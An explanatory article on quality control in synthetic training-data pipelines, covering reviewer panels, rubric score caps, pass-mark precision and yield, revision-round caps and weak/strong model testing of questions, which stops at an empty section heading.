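| 3 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4.50 |

The mean was exactly 8.0, so two mistaken reviewers nearly got a wrong answer into the dataset. The system sent the answer to the adjudicator because the standard deviation was 2.48, then dropped it after the adjudicator scored it far below 8.

The third reviewer reached the right verdict, but its scores are odd. It commented that the arithmetic was wrong, yet it gave correctness its highest score, 6, and ethicality its lowest, 3, even though the sum was harmless. This looks like a strong halo effect. The reviewer seems to have judged the response poor overall and given low scores across the rubric without much regard to what each dimension meant.

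The adjudicator also returned seven scores for six dimensions: 4, 2, 5, 5, 5, 1 and 5. They add up to 27, so their average is 3.9, but the paper gives 4.5, which is 27 divided by six. The response fails either way, but an error like this could change the verdict on a response closer to the pass mark. The code should therefore check the number of scores before averaging them.

GRA's rule has two weaknesses that don't show up in the case. The first is that the adjudicator sees only examples with a mean of at least 8, so it can't restore any that scored lower. If two reviewers gave a response 10 and a third gave it 3.9, the mean would be 7.97 and the system would reject it without adjudication. The second is that the standard deviation measures disagreement between reviewers, not between dimensions. If all three gave a response 1 for correctness and 10 for everything else, each would average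 8.5. The deviation would be zero, and the response would pass even though every reviewer considered it wrong. A minimum score for correctness would prevent this.

A panel can also let a minority reject an output. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested a rule that rejected an output if at least four members of a larger panel voted "invalid". This caught 30.9% of invalid outputs, compared with 19.2% under majority voting, and still accepted 95.5% of valid ones. Both rules missed most invalid outputs because the models were too inclined to accept them. Adding reviewers helps less than it would if they were independent, because they share mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges provided as much information as about 3.5 independent ones.

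### What GRA's experiments found

Gao and colleagues trained two models on the accepted data and gave them ten standard tests. The table shows average scores across three starting datasets. The last column shows scores for training on data written by Qwen2.5 72B, a single model about ten times as large as those in GRA.

| Model trained | Starting data | GRA data | Data from the large model |
|---|---|---|---|
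| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.5 | 61.2 | 52.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.2 | 51.6 | 52.1 |

The GRA figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers built the data in five stages and reported the stage with the best test average. Even so, the small models together produced data about as useful as the large model's for Llama and much more useful for Qwen.

The reviewing seems to have contributed less than the design suggests. With Llama 3.1 8B as the only reviewer, the trained model did barely better than with no review. Review by the full panel gave better results than either. Gao and colleagues suggest that a single small model may be too weak to judge quality, or that the unreviewed data was already good. Replacing the adjudicator with a majority vote lowered performance by only 0.73%.

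Gao and colleagues also varied which models played which roles. The trained Qwen model averaged 52.07 when Llama 3.1 8B played every role, 48.59 when five models each kept a fixed role, and 59.52 when the roles rotated at random. They take this as support for collaboration between models, but rotation changes who writes as well as who reviews. Under fixed roles, one model presumably wrote everything, and the result was worse than with Llama alone despite the mixed panel of reviewers. Rotation probably helped because examples from five writers are more varied, although the fixed writer may simply have been a poor one.

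### Capping the score for a critical error

LeVine, Evers and colleagues (2026), in *RubricRefine*, use caps to stop minor strengths from hiding a major fault. Their loop repairs programs that call software tools before the programs run; it doesn't produce training data. For each task, a model writes a rubric from the tools' documentation. A reviewer marks every item in the rubric as a pass or fail, then gives the program a score from 1 to 10 within these limits:

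- A program that lacks a required step or tool call scores between 1 and 4.
- A program that has the main steps but fails any critical check, such as the order of the calls or the values passed to them, scores at most 7.
- A program with only minor faults scores 8 or 9.
- A program can score 10 only if it passes every critical check.

In one example, a program calls a hotel-booking tool with "-pool", meaning a hotel without a pool. The tool has no such option, but the program would run without an error and return the wrong hotels. Under the caps, the program can't score above 7, however good the rest of the code is. The reviewer suggests searching for hotels with a gym and then removing those with a pool, and the revised program scores 10.

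The loop stops as soon as a version scores 10. Otherwise it stops when two versions in a row fail to beat the best score so far, or when it has scored five versions. The system then uses the version with the highest score, so a program that fails a critical check can still be used if no other version scores higher. The score caps exist only as instructions in the reviewer's prompt, and a reviewer could fail to apply them. A developer could avoid that risk by having ordinary code calculate the score from the list of passes and fails.

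Across seven models, RubricRefine solved 86% of a set of multi-step tasks. A single attempt solved 62%, and revision with free-form comments solved 64%. A version with one general rubric for all tasks reached 78%, so writing a rubric for each task added eight points. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the caps.

The reviewer's comments were useful even where its scores were not. For Gemma 4 26B, one of the smaller models, using the rubric score to choose among five programs worked no better than choosing without a rubric, but revising with the list of failed checks raised its success rate from 50% to 85%. The middling scores were unreliable, though 87% of the programs that scored 10 were correct.

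No rule for combining scores can make up for a false criterion. LeVine and colleagues tested RubricRefine with documentation that gave the wrong names for the tools' inputs. The rubric then required the wrong names, and the loop changed correct programs to use them. GPT-4o's success rate was 42% with RubricRefine and 60% without it.

### Keeping a changing rubric steady

RubricRefine keeps each rubric fixed while it revises a program, so a higher score can't come from an easier rubric. EduAlign changes the rubric's wording between rounds. It covers 330 combinations of school subject, age group and type of task. For each combination, GPT-5 writes a batch of questions and answers, scores them, and then rewrites both the generator's instructions and the rubric's descriptions. It may clarify what a criterion means, but it may not add, remove or rename one. Each round produces a new batch instead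 of revising the old items. The process runs for up to five rounds and ends early if a batch fails to beat the best average score so far.

This makes progress hard to interpret. If the average rises from 3.8 to 4.2, the answers may have improved, or the new wording may be more lenient. Song, Lu and colleagues therefore keep two fixed question-answer pairs for each combination, which they call anchors, and score them again under each new rubric. If an anchor rises from 3 to 4, either the rubric has shifted or the scoring is noisy, because the anchor's text hasn't changed.

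EduAlign issues a warning when the anchors' scores drift, but the warning doesn't affect whether it keeps the batch, so a new batch can still beat the old one because its rubric is easier. Two anchors are also too few to cover a six-point scale. A rubric could become more lenient towards weak answers while two strong anchors stay at 5. It would be safer to score the old and new batches under the same rubric before comparing them.

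To test whether the process helped, Song, Lu and colleagues trained one scoring model on examples from before the revisions and another on examples from after them. They then compared both models' scores with ten experts' judgements of 500 answers. The second model's scores correlated more closely with the experts' judgements, at 0.76 rather than 0.62 for helpfulness, 0.84 rather than 0.69 for personalisation, and 0.89 rather than 0.71 for creativity. These gains are large, but the 500 answers came from the revised data, which gave the second model an advantage. The generator's instructions also changed along with the rubric, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the gain came from better descriptions of the scores.

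## Where should the pass mark be set?

PaDA-Agent passes a batch at 7 out of 10, GRA passes a response at 8, and RubricRefine keeps revising until a program scores 10. These marks don't show which system is strictest, because that depends on how often each reviewer passes good drafts and bad ones. Raising the mark normally makes a reviewer pass fewer of both, so fewer bad items enter the dataset, but the developer also loses good ones and has to generate more drafts.

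### Precision and yield

Let q be the share of drafts that are good. The true-pass rate, t, is the chance that one review accepts a good draft, and the false-pass rate, f, is the chance that it accepts a bad one. The yield is the share of all drafts that the reviewer accepts:

yield = qt + (1 − q)f

The first term covers good drafts that pass, and the second covers bad drafts that pass. Precision is the share of accepted drafts that are good:

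precision = qt ÷ yield

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 drafts, of which 600 are good, so q is 0.6. The table compares two pass marks.

| | Lenient mark (t = 0.9, f = 0.3) | Strict mark (t = 0.6, f = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Good drafts accepted | 540 | 360 |
| Bad drafts accepted | 120 | 20 |
| Yield | 66% | 38% |
| Precision | 82% | 95% |
| Drafts written per accepted item | 1.5 | 2.6 |

Moving to the strict mark keeps out another 100 bad drafts but loses 180 good ones. If the number of drafts is fixed, the strict mark helps only if a bad example does more than 1.8 times as much harm in training as a good one does good. If the developer can generate more drafts to make up the shortfall, a dataset of 1,000 accepted items would take about 2,630 drafts under the strict mark instead of 1,520, and would contain about 53 bad items instead of 182.

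The harm a bad item does depends on what the data is for. Nearly half the examples in Self-Instruct had some fault, but training on them still improved GPT-3 a lot. If a developer instead wants to train a model to ignore irrelevant numbers in word problems, such as Mia's age in a question about her shopping bill, even a few answers that add her age to the total could undo the training.

In a loop, one drawback of a strict pass mark is extra rounds of revision. The formulas apply to a single review, but each further review gives a bad item another chance to pass.

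Precision depends on the ratio of good to bad items in the dataset, which equals the ratio among the drafts multiplied by t/f. Here there are 1.5 good drafts for every bad one. The lenient mark multiplies that by 3, giving 4.5 good items per bad one, and the strict mark multiplies it by 12, giving 18. A higher mark therefore improves precision only if it cuts f by a larger proportion than t. If a reviewer scored at random, t and f would be equal at every mark, so precision would stay at 60%.

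Precision depends on the generator as much as on the pass mark. If only 20% of drafts were good, precision would fall to 43% under the lenient mark and 75% under the strict one. If 90% were good, the lenient mark would give 96%, slightly higher than the strict mark's figure in the table. Moving from easy questions to hard ones usually lowers q, so with the same reviewer and pass mark, a larger share of accepted items will be bad.

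### What some pipelines chose

In *FineInstructions*, Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) turned web documents into more than a billion pairs of instructions and answers. Flow Judge, a small reviewer with 3.8 billion parameters, scored each pair from 1 (irrelevant or off-topic) to 5 (answers the query with nothing extraneous, vague or repetitive), and the researchers kept pairs that scored at least 4.

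A reviewer has to be cheap to run at that scale, but cheap reviewers can be noisy. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025), a report by a company that makes a competing evaluator, collects published results for Flow Judge and other models. On two tests, Flow Judge's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.40 and 0.46, compared with 0.69 and 0.64 for Llama 3.3 70B. When the correlation is lower, the scores of good and bad drafts overlap more, so a pass mark of 4 separates them less well.

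Bhushan, Pulivarthi and colleagues (2026), in *DKL*, set the pass mark at 10 out of 10, though they used it to filter test questions, not training data. Their project teaches models the contents of technical manuals. Llama 3.1 70B rated each question and its reference answer on accuracy (up to 3 points), relevance (2), clarity (2) and usefulness (3). The filter removed 26% of the questions about one manual and 32% of those about another. One rejected question was about a program's memory and processor use, and its reference answer gave both as "Not specified".

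Experts also examined 100 pairs and marked 24 as ill-formed, meaning vague, incomplete or unclear out of context. The filter caught 17 of these (about 71%) and let 7 through. If it removed 29% of the sample, its average for the two manuals, it also dropped 12 of the 76 sound pairs. It would then have kept about 84% of sound pairs (t) and 29% of ill-formed ones (f), raising precision from 76% to about 90%. These rates are close to those for the lenient mark in the table, even though the filter had no higher mark available.

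When a reviewer answers only yes or no, its strictness depends on its instructions. In *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data*, Bashir, Khalid and colleagues (2026) generated questions and answers from German statutes. They told GPT-4 to be strict and literal, and to approve a pair only if the statute answered the question, the text fully supported the answer, and the pair didn't repeat another. GPT-4 approved 23,905 of 31,777 pairs, or 75%. To get a different share, the researchers would have had to reword the prompt and review every pair again. With numerical scores, a developer can try several pass marks on the same set of reviews.

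### Why a mark doesn't carry over to another reviewer

Models tend to bunch their scores around a few values. For example, *AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) asked ChatGPT to score the accuracy of all 52,002 examples in Stanford Alpaca from 0 to 5, and ChatGPT used half-point steps. A pass mark of 4.5 kept 9,229 examples, while a pass mark of 4 kept about 39,000, so about 30,000 examples, more than half the dataset, scored exactly 4. No pass mark could have selected the best 20,000, because the examples that scored 4 were all tied.

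ChatGPT also seems to have rarely used the bottom of the scale. It gave a 2 to an empty reply to a request for a company logo, and a 2.5 to a reply that read "No output required". The same 4.5 pass mark rejected about 80% of Dolly, a set of 15,000 examples written by people, so a score below 4.5 didn't mean that an answer was bad.

When Chen and colleagues tried Claude 2 as the reviewer, it gave only whole-number scores, so a pass mark of 4.5 would have the same effect as a pass mark of 5. They suggest a longer scale, though a model may bunch its scores on that too. Averaging several criteria or several reviews can also separate tied scores.

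Reviewers also differ in severity. In *Judging Quality Across Languages*, Ali, Brack and colleagues (2025) built JQL, a filter that selects web pages for the first stage of a model's training. Three language models, Gemma, Mistral and Llama, scored pages in 35 languages from 0 to 5 for educational value. The researchers then trained a small, fast scorer to imitate each model.

The three scorers ranked pages in much the same order, with correlations above 0.87 (1 would mean identical rankings). But the scorer based on Gemma consistently gave higher scores than the one based on Mistral, which gave higher scores than the one based on Llama. A pass mark of 3 would therefore let through more pages with Gemma's scorer than with Llama's. Gemma itself ranked pages most like the human annotators did, but was relatively poor at matching their exact scores. Ali and colleagues conclude that fixed cutoffs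 "lack general validity" unless extensive experiments support them.

A pass mark can also be set as a percentile. In one version of a filter, a page had to score above the 60th percentile with all three scorers, and in the other, above the 70th. Compared with an existing rule-based filter, the first version kept 4.8% more text and the second kept 15.8% less, though models trained on the second selection did better in tests.

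A percentile pass mark corrects for a harsh or lenient reviewer because it moves with the reviewer's scores. However, it controls how many examples are accepted, not what share of them are good, so it accepts the top 30% of a batch even if the whole batch is terrible. It also can't separate examples with tied scores. In the Alpaca data, the top 30% would end partway through the examples that scored 4.

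Percentile pass marks are also awkward in a revision loop because the loop judges items one at a time. The developer has to score a trial batch first and convert the percentile into a fixed score. If the system kept recalculating the percentile as revisions improved the scores, the pass mark would rise too, and the loop would keep rejecting the same share of items.

### Calibrating the mark

To find out what a reviewer's scores mean, a developer can have people label a sample of drafts as good or bad without seeing the scores. The sample needs to include drafts the reviewer would reject, because labelling only accepted drafts gives an estimate of precision but doesn't show how many good drafts are rejected.

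Suppose people label 200 drafts, 120 as good and 80 as bad. The developer then counts how many of each would pass at different marks, as in this invented example.

| Pass mark | Good drafts accepted (of 120) | Bad drafts accepted (of 80) | Yield | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 116 | 44 | 80% | 73% |
| 7 | 108 | 24 | 66% | 82% |
| 8 | 96 | 12 | 54% | 89% |
| 9 | 72 | 4 | 38% | 95% |
| 10 | 30 | 2 | 16% | 94% |

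Marks of 7 and 9 match the lenient and strict settings from earlier. A developer who needs at least 85% precision would choose 8, the lowest mark that reaches it. Raising the mark from 9 to 10 would reject more than half of the good drafts that pass at 9, with no gain in precision.

A sample this small gives only a rough answer. At a mark of 9, the false-pass rate of 5% is based on four bad drafts that passed, and the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 12%. That uncertainty alone would put precision between 88% and 98%. The 71% in *DKL* is even less certain because it is based on 24 ill-formed pairs, and the true figure could plausibly be from about 50% to 85%.

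The pass mark that performs best on a sample may do so partly by luck, so it is safer to choose the mark on one set of labels and check it on another. The developer should repeat both steps after changing the reviewer, the rubric or the generator. Revised drafts may need their own labels, since a mark that works on first drafts won't necessarily work on text written to satisfy the reviewer.

For JQL, Ali and colleagues collected human labels for 511 documents. They took 100 documents at each score from 0 to 4 in an existing dataset, plus all 11 available at 5. Sampling evenly gives more information about rare scores, but a developer has to weight each score by how common it is in the full data before calculating yield or precision from the sample.

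The labels also need care. In a pilot, some of JQL's annotators misunderstood the task despite written guidelines, so the researchers added a training session. Three people then labelled each document, and a majority agreed on the score for 78.5% of them. If people disagree about what counts as good, a developer has to settle the definition before adjusting the pass mark.

Ali and colleagues used their labels to choose among reviewers, and Bhushan and colleagues used theirs to check a pass mark they had already set. Similar labels could also be used to choose the pass mark.

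Another approach, which takes more compute, is to train a model on the data selected by each mark and compare the results. Atla did this while building an evaluator from public datasets. It scored four of the largest with a reward model, trained to predict which answers people prefer, and chose a separate cutoff for each through trial training runs. *Atla Selene Mini* reports that filtering clearly beat random selection of the same number of examples on some datasets but made less difference on others. So a cutoff that works for one dataset may not work for another, even with the same scorer.

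### What a high mark favours

Two pass marks can have the same precision but accept different kinds of good items. A high mark may favour items that give the reviewer little to criticise, such as simple questions with one undisputed answer.

The examples that Chen and colleagues print from the Alpaca data fit this pattern. The tasks in the three that scored 5 are to say whether London is the capital of France, give the English meaning of "Bonne chance", and finish the saying that begins "An apple a day". A paragraph comparing commercial and investment banks scored 4. ChatGPT was told to rate accuracy, but its main criticisms were a lack of specific examples and too little detail. A pass mark of 4.5 lets the proverb into the dataset but excludes the banking paragraph.

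These are only a few examples, but the figures for programming show the same pattern. The pass mark removed 88% of the 718 examples that mentioned certain programming languages, compared with 82% of the whole dataset. This left 85 programming examples, instead of the roughly 127 that would have remained at the average removal rate. The model trained on the filtered data showed no advantage in coding over one trained on all the data, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the shortage of programming examples.

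The German law questions came in four levels of difficulty, which makes it possible to compare how many passed at each.

| Level | Type of question | Generated | Kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What a provision states | 12,048 | 9,993 | 83% |
| 2 | The same kind of point, phrased as a client would ask it | 12,194 | 8,986 | 74% |
| 3 | Applying a provision to a realistic situation | 7,094 | 4,485 | 63% |
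| 4 | Combining several provisions | 441 | 441 | 100% |

The rejection rate rose with difficulty up to level 3, and that level's share of the dataset fell from 22% to 19%. Bashir and colleagues write that rejections were concentrated in levels 1 and 2, which is true of the number of rejections because those levels had the most questions. The higher rejection rate for harder questions may have been justified, since a generator probably makes more mistakes on them. Human labels for each level would show whether the reviewer was also rejecting a larger share of the good questions as difficulty rose.

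Level 4 doesn't fit the pattern, but its perfect pass rate is hard to interpret. The generator had instructions to write nothing if it couldn't build a valid scenario, which may have kept out weak questions. But the printed reviewing prompt is worded for pairs from a single clause, so it may have been a poor test of questions that combine several clauses.

A high pass mark can also favor answers of a certain length. *Atla Selene Mini* lists a preference for longer responses among the known biases of model judges. With such a reviewer, a high mark would fill the dataset with long answers, whereas the top-scoring Alpaca examples were short. Whether a high mark favors short or long answers probably depends on the rubric. A short answer contains fewer claims that could be wrong, which helps if the criterion is accuracy, but a criterion such as helpfulness may reward the extra detail that fits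 in a long one.

A developer can check for these effects by comparing the accepted and rejected items by topic, difficulty and length. If one category has nearly disappeared from the accepted items, the developer can set a separate mark for it or accept the same percentage of items from every category. Equal percentages preserve the original mix but lower precision in the categories where the generator is weakest. For those categories, it may be better to generate more drafts and keep the mark high.

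## How many rounds of revision are worth running?

A cap on rounds saves money and limits how many chances a bad item gets to pass. A reviewer that wrongly passes 30% of bad items on one reading will pass more of them if it reads each one four times.

### What repeated review does to a dataset

This example uses the lenient pass mark from the last section. Of 1,000 drafts, 600 are good. Each review has a 90% chance of passing a good item and a 30% chance of passing a bad one. With a cap of three revision rounds, an item can have up to four reviews, and it enters the dataset the first time it passes. We assume that an item's chance of passing a review depends only on whether it is good or bad at that point, not on earlier verdicts.

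Suppose first that revision changes the wording but repairs nothing. A good item is excluded only if it fails all four reviews, which has a probability of 0.1⁴, or 0.0001. A bad item fails all four with a probability of 0.7⁴, or 0.24, so 76% of bad items are accepted.

yield = 0.6 × 0.9999 + 0.4 × 0.7599 = 0.904

precision = (0.6 × 0.9999) ÷ 0.904 = 0.664

After one review, the yield was 66% and the precision was 82%. Three more reviews added 244 items to the dataset, and 184 of them were bad.

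Suppose each revision repairs half of the bad items and harms none of the good ones. The first review passes 540 good items and 120 bad ones, and sends back 60 good and 280 bad. Revision repairs 140 of the bad ones, so the second review receives 200 good items and 140 bad. It passes 180 of the good items and 42 of the bad ones. Repeating these steps gives the right-hand half of the table.

| Reviews so far | Yield, nothing repaired | Precision, nothing repaired | Yield, half repaired | Precision, half repaired |
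|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 82% | 66% | 82% |
| 2 | 80% | 74% | 88% | 82% |
| 3 | 86% | 70% | 96% | 82% |
| 4 | 90% | 66% | 99% | 82% |

Precision barely changes in the second case because the revised items contain 1.4 good items for every bad one, close to the first drafts' 1.5. Filling 986 places in the dataset takes roughly 1,500 drafts and revisions, and filtering fresh drafts would take the same number. At these rates, revising is better than writing new drafts only if it repairs more than about half of the faults, if a rewrite takes less compute than a new draft, or if the particular item is worth saving, such as a rare type of patient record.

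Even perfect revision would raise precision only to 88%, because the 120 bad items that passed the first review were never sent back. In this model, the loop raises yield much more than precision. A large gain in precision has to come from a better reviewer or a higher pass mark, though the loop can make a high mark more practical by recovering lost yield. The strict mark from the last section, which passes 60% of good items and 5% of bad ones, gave a yield of 38% and a precision of 95% after one review. With three rounds that each repair half of the bad items, the yield rises to 90% and the precision to 96%.

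A high cap gives items that revision can't fix more chances to pass by mistake. Beam's developers allowed ten rounds, which means up to eleven reviews. If the reviews were independent, 98% of the bad items that never improved would pass at least one of eleven at the lenient mark, and 43% would at the strict mark.

The independence assumption makes these figures pessimistic. A reviewer that rejects an item for a clear fault will probably reject it again if the fault is still there. If its verdicts on unrepaired items never changed, extra reviews would let in no more bad items, and precision in the first case would stay at 82%. Real reviewers fall between these two extremes, since new wording can change the verdict without removing the fault. But the figures also assume that revision does no harm, which is optimistic because a rewrite can break something that was right.

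### Measurements on training data

In *OptMATH*, Lu, Xie and colleagues (2025) made data for teaching models to turn a written planning problem, such as scheduling deliveries, into code that finds the best solution. DeepSeek-V3 started from the mathematics and wrote a description of a matching real-world problem, then criticised and rewrote it. Another model translated the description into code, and a program solved both the original and the translated version. They kept the example only if both versions had the same optimal value, such as the same lowest cost.

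In a trial on 500 examples, Lu and colleagues got an acceptance rate of 61.56% with one rewrite. Any number of rewrites beat none, but the rate went up and down with further rewrites, so they settled on one. Differences of a few points could be chance in a sample of that size.

This measures the effect of revision better than the yield of an ordinary loop does. The program checked each description only once, after the last rewrite, so extra rounds gave bad descriptions no extra chances to pass. The check was also reliable. Two different problems can share an optimal value, so a wrong description could pass, but when the researchers examined 1% of the dataset by hand, 99.6% of the examples matched.

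In *RODS*, Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on a trained model. While an agent that calls software tools is training, their system writes practice tasks for it. A planner model chooses a sequence of function calls, which the system runs in a simulated environment. If a call fails, another model looks for a setting to change, such as opening a closed stock market. The planner also receives a description of the failure and a list of functions to avoid. The system makes up to three attempts.

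When the researchers removed this feedback and had the system retry with a fresh random plan, the trained agent's score fell from 56.00% to 53.87%. An agent trained without any generated tasks scored 50.00%, so retrying without feedback kept almost two-thirds of the gain from generated tasks. The test had 400 tasks, so the 2.13-point loss amounts to eight or nine tasks and could be due to chance, although scores fell in all four task categories, by 1 to 3.5 points. The feedback came from failed function calls, so the experiment doesn't show how much a reviewer's comments would help.

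RODS also uses a model reviewer but allows much less revision. When the reviewer rejects a task, another model decides where the fault lies. If the function calls are wrong, the system drops the task immediately. If the only fault is the wording of the user's request, the system rewrites the request once and reviews the task again, and a second rejection is final. Sorting the faults first avoids revising tasks that a rewrite can't fix.

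### Measurements on test questions and finished outputs

The other round counts come from work that didn't produce training data. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) used a loop to build a test in *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*, and they forbid its use in training. The test measures whether a model prefers the better of two answers. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the answers and GPT-4.1 checked them against a rubric, with a cap of five iterations. The better answer had to meet every criterion, which took 2.3 iterations on average, and fewer than 3% of answers never passed. Most of these failures involved criteria that interacted or conflicted.

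The worse answer had to fail chosen criteria and still meet all the others. In one example, the answer gives a pharmacist sound advice about a heart infection but never asks about local antibiotic resistance. These answers needed 3.1 iterations on average, and about 8% never passed. Sometimes the defect was too subtle for GPT-4.1 to detect, but more often the generator accidentally made the answer fail another criterion. The researchers had tried to prevent this by listing the criteria the answer already met and telling the generator to keep meeting them.

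These figures suggest that the feedback did more than provide extra attempts. If every attempt had the same chance of passing, an average of 2.3 attempts would leave about 8% of answers failing after five, but under 3% failed. An average of 3.1 would leave about 25% failing, but only 8% did. So the chance of passing must have risen in later attempts. The answers may have improved, or they may only have become more likely to pass GPT-4.1's review.

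The researchers themselves checked 100 finished pairs of answers by hand and found that 92 were correct. The loop eventually passed nearly everything, yet about one pair in twelve was still wrong, as one would expect if the loop mostly increases yield.

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) revised "skills", short written guides that an agent reads before starting a task, in *Write, Execute, Refine*. GPT-5.1 wrote the first versions, and GPT-4o attempted practice tasks with each guide. The researchers had trained a small model to rewrite the guides based on which attempts succeeded and which failed. They then merged the rewritten guides for each type of task and tested them on 150 new tasks.

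| Revisions | Success rate | Equivalent number of tasks (of 150) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.28% | 101 |
| 1 | 70.67% | 106 |
| 2 | 76.63% | 115 |
| 3 | 75.33% | 113 |

GPT-4o solved 68.83% of the tasks with no guide, so the unrevised guides were no help. The whole gain came from the first two revisions. The score fell by two tasks after the third, which is too few to show that the third revision did harm, but the result gives no reason to run a third.

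One practice task shows why a second revision can be worth more than the first. The agent had to create a file and then calculate a figure, and it failed both attempts with the original guide. The first revision added an instruction to create a missing file before writing to it. One of the next two attempts succeeded, and the other failed in the calculation, a problem that the first two failures couldn't have revealed. The second revision added an instruction to collect all the values first and round only the final result, and the next two attempts both succeeded.

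In *Simple Role Assignment is Extraordinarily Effective for Safety Alignment* (2026), Zhou, Ding and colleagues tried to make a model's replies safer without training it. They instructed the generator and its critics to act in roles such as a mother or a school principal. Any critic could reject a reply and say why, and the generator kept revising until every critic accepted or the rounds ran out. They report that most of the benefit came in the first one to three rounds, especially the first. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues also found that the first revision removed most of the harm. Safety may be an unusually easy case, though, because a model can make a harmful reply safe in one step by refusing, and there is no equivalent one-step fix for a flawed physics problem.

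LeVine and colleagues also found that most tasks needed at most one revision. In RubricRefine, their system for repairing programs before they run, about 90% of tasks reached the top score within two rounds, counting the first draft as round one.

All of these studies support a low cap, usually one to three revisions, but none shows that later rounds are useless for every item. The items still in the loop by round four are the hardest, and an average over all items is weak evidence about them.

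### Can a model correct itself without outside feedback?

The early plateau may occur because the reviewer soon stops producing useful feedback. In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported that language models often fail to correct their own reasoning without external feedback. The weak results for mathematics in *Self-Refine*, from the same year, fit this finding.

Later results support this in part. LeVine and colleagues ran Self-Refine on programs that call software tools and compared it with a single attempt. Self-Refine lowered the success rate of five models by three to six percentage points, including GPT-4.1 (from 65% to 60%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (from 74% to 71%). But it raised the success rate of two open models by 21 points each, Gemma 4 26B (from 50% to 71%) and Qwen3.6 27B (from 46% to 67%). Those two had the weakest first attempts, so they had more mistakes to fix and fewer correct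 programs to break.

RubricRefine raised the success rate of all seven models to between 84% and 88% without running any of the programs. As in self-correction, the same model writes the program, the rubric and the review, but the rubric comes from the tools' documentation, which gives the reviewer something definite to compare the program with. When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reviewer and kept GPT-4.1 as the generator, the success rate rose only from 85.2% to 86.1%. So in this task, the reviewer's criteria seem to matter more than whether the reviewer and generator are different models.

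External feedback helps only if it can detect the fault. LeVine and colleagues also tested Self-Debug, a method that runs the program and revises it only if it crashes. It averaged 74% across the seven models, better than a single attempt but well below RubricRefine's 86%. The most common mistakes in these tasks, such as the "-pool" request, don't cause a crash, so they don't trigger a revision.

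The generator also has to be able to use the feedback. Peng and colleagues had Qwen3 4B, the small model they later trained, revise the guides. Before training, it saw the same records of success and failure but made the guides slightly worse, lowering the success rate from 67.28% to 66.61%. On a second test, of customer service tasks, the rate fell from 47.70% to 40.43%. After training, the same model reached 76.63% on the first test and 52.93% on the second. Similarly, in Jiang and colleagues' experiment with exact feedback, GLM-4 9B rarely managed to fix its own drafts.

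Huang and colleagues' finding is therefore still a sensible default, but it is too broad as a rule. Before adding rounds, a developer can check what information the reviewer will have in round two that the generator lacked when it wrote the draft. For Mia's shopping problem, this could be a separately calculated total. If the reviewer only rereads the same problem with the same general instructions, a second round is unlikely to find much that the first one missed.

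### When to stop

The simplest rule is to accept an item the first time it passes. This takes the least compute, but it accepts every bad item that passes by luck. A developer can guard against this by requiring a passed item to pass once more without further revision. In the earlier example with half of the bad items repaired, the loop accepted 804 good items and 182 bad ones. An independent second check at the same lenient mark would keep 723 of the good items and 55 of the bad ones. Precision would rise from 82% to 93%, while the yield would fall from 99% to 78%.

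The second check has to make different mistakes from the first. If the same model reads the same text with the same instructions, it tends to repeat its verdict, so the second check helps much less. Beam's developers used a judge from a different model family for their final check.

Another rule is to stop revising an item when its score stops improving. This saves money on drafts that are stuck, but it can end the loop too soon if one failure to improve is enough to trigger it. In Peng and colleagues' tests on file-handling tasks, the first revision lowered the success rate from 63.16% to 60.53%, and the second raised it to 71.05%. A loop that stopped after the first revision would have missed the better guide. RubricRefine's rule would have found it, because it waits for two failures in a row.

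The loop can also keep the best version so far, but the highest of several scores tends to be too high. Suppose four versions of an item all deserve a 6, and the reviewer's scores are normally distributed around 6 with a standard deviation of 1. A single score reaches 7 about 16% of the time, but the highest of the four reaches 7 about half the time. For training data, a safer method is to choose a version by its score and then use a fresh review to decide whether it passes.

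A stricter rule is to keep a revision only if it improves a result that the reviewer doesn't control. SkillOpt, a method that Peng and colleagues compared with their own, accepts a change to a guide only if the agent then does better on tasks held back for checking. It scored 75.27%, close to their system's 76.63%. This rule takes many more runs of the agent, so it makes more sense for a guide that thousands of tasks will share than for a single training example.

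To choose the cap, a developer can run a trial with a high cap, record the round in which each item passed, and have people label a sample from each round. The share of good items among those that passed in each round shows whether revision is working. In the first case in the table, where nothing was repaired, 82% of the items that passed the first review were good, compared with 39% at the second and 8% at the third. In the case with half repaired, the share stayed at about 81% to 82% in every review. If the share falls in later rounds, as in the first case, the cap should be lower. If it holds steady, the choice depends on whether another rewrite takes less compute than a new draft.

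## Can the reviewer test the data instead of only reading it?

Mia's shopping problem is meant to catch out a small model that adds up every number in a problem. A reviewer that only reads the problem has to guess whether the small model will make this mistake. Giving the problem to the small model is a more direct test. If the model adds Mia's age to the bill and answers £25, the problem exposes the weakness. If a much stronger model answers £14, the reference answer is probably right. The generator can also use these results in the next round.

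### How Autodata tests a question

Kulikov and colleagues, at Meta, built their Autodata system around this kind of test. For computer science questions, it takes one research paper at a time and goes through these steps:

1. A "challenger", which does the generator's job, reads the paper and writes a question, some background, a reference answer and a rubric of 10 to 15 weighted criteria.
2. A verifier reads the result and rejects it if the background gives away the answer, the question only tests recall, or the rubric is poor.
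3. A weak model, Qwen3.5 4B, answers three times without seeing the paper, and a judge scores each answer against the rubric.
4. If the weak model scores low enough, a strong model about 100 times as large, Qwen3.5 397B, also answers three times.
5. If the question fails at any point, the main agent reports the reason and the challenger writes another.

A question passes if the strong model averages at least 0.65, the weak model averages below 0.5, and the gap is at least 20 percentage points. The first two conditions already guarantee a gap of more than 15 points, so the third excludes only questions that barely meet both. The weak model has little to learn from a question it already answers well, and a low score from the strong model may mean that the question is impossible or the rubric is wrong.

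Autodata's challenger receives the failed questions, sorted by the reason they failed, and has to write an entirely new one from a different angle. This should avoid the anchoring that Verma found in models that saw their own failed programs, but it also means Autodata never repairs a question that has one small fault.

### What the tests rejected

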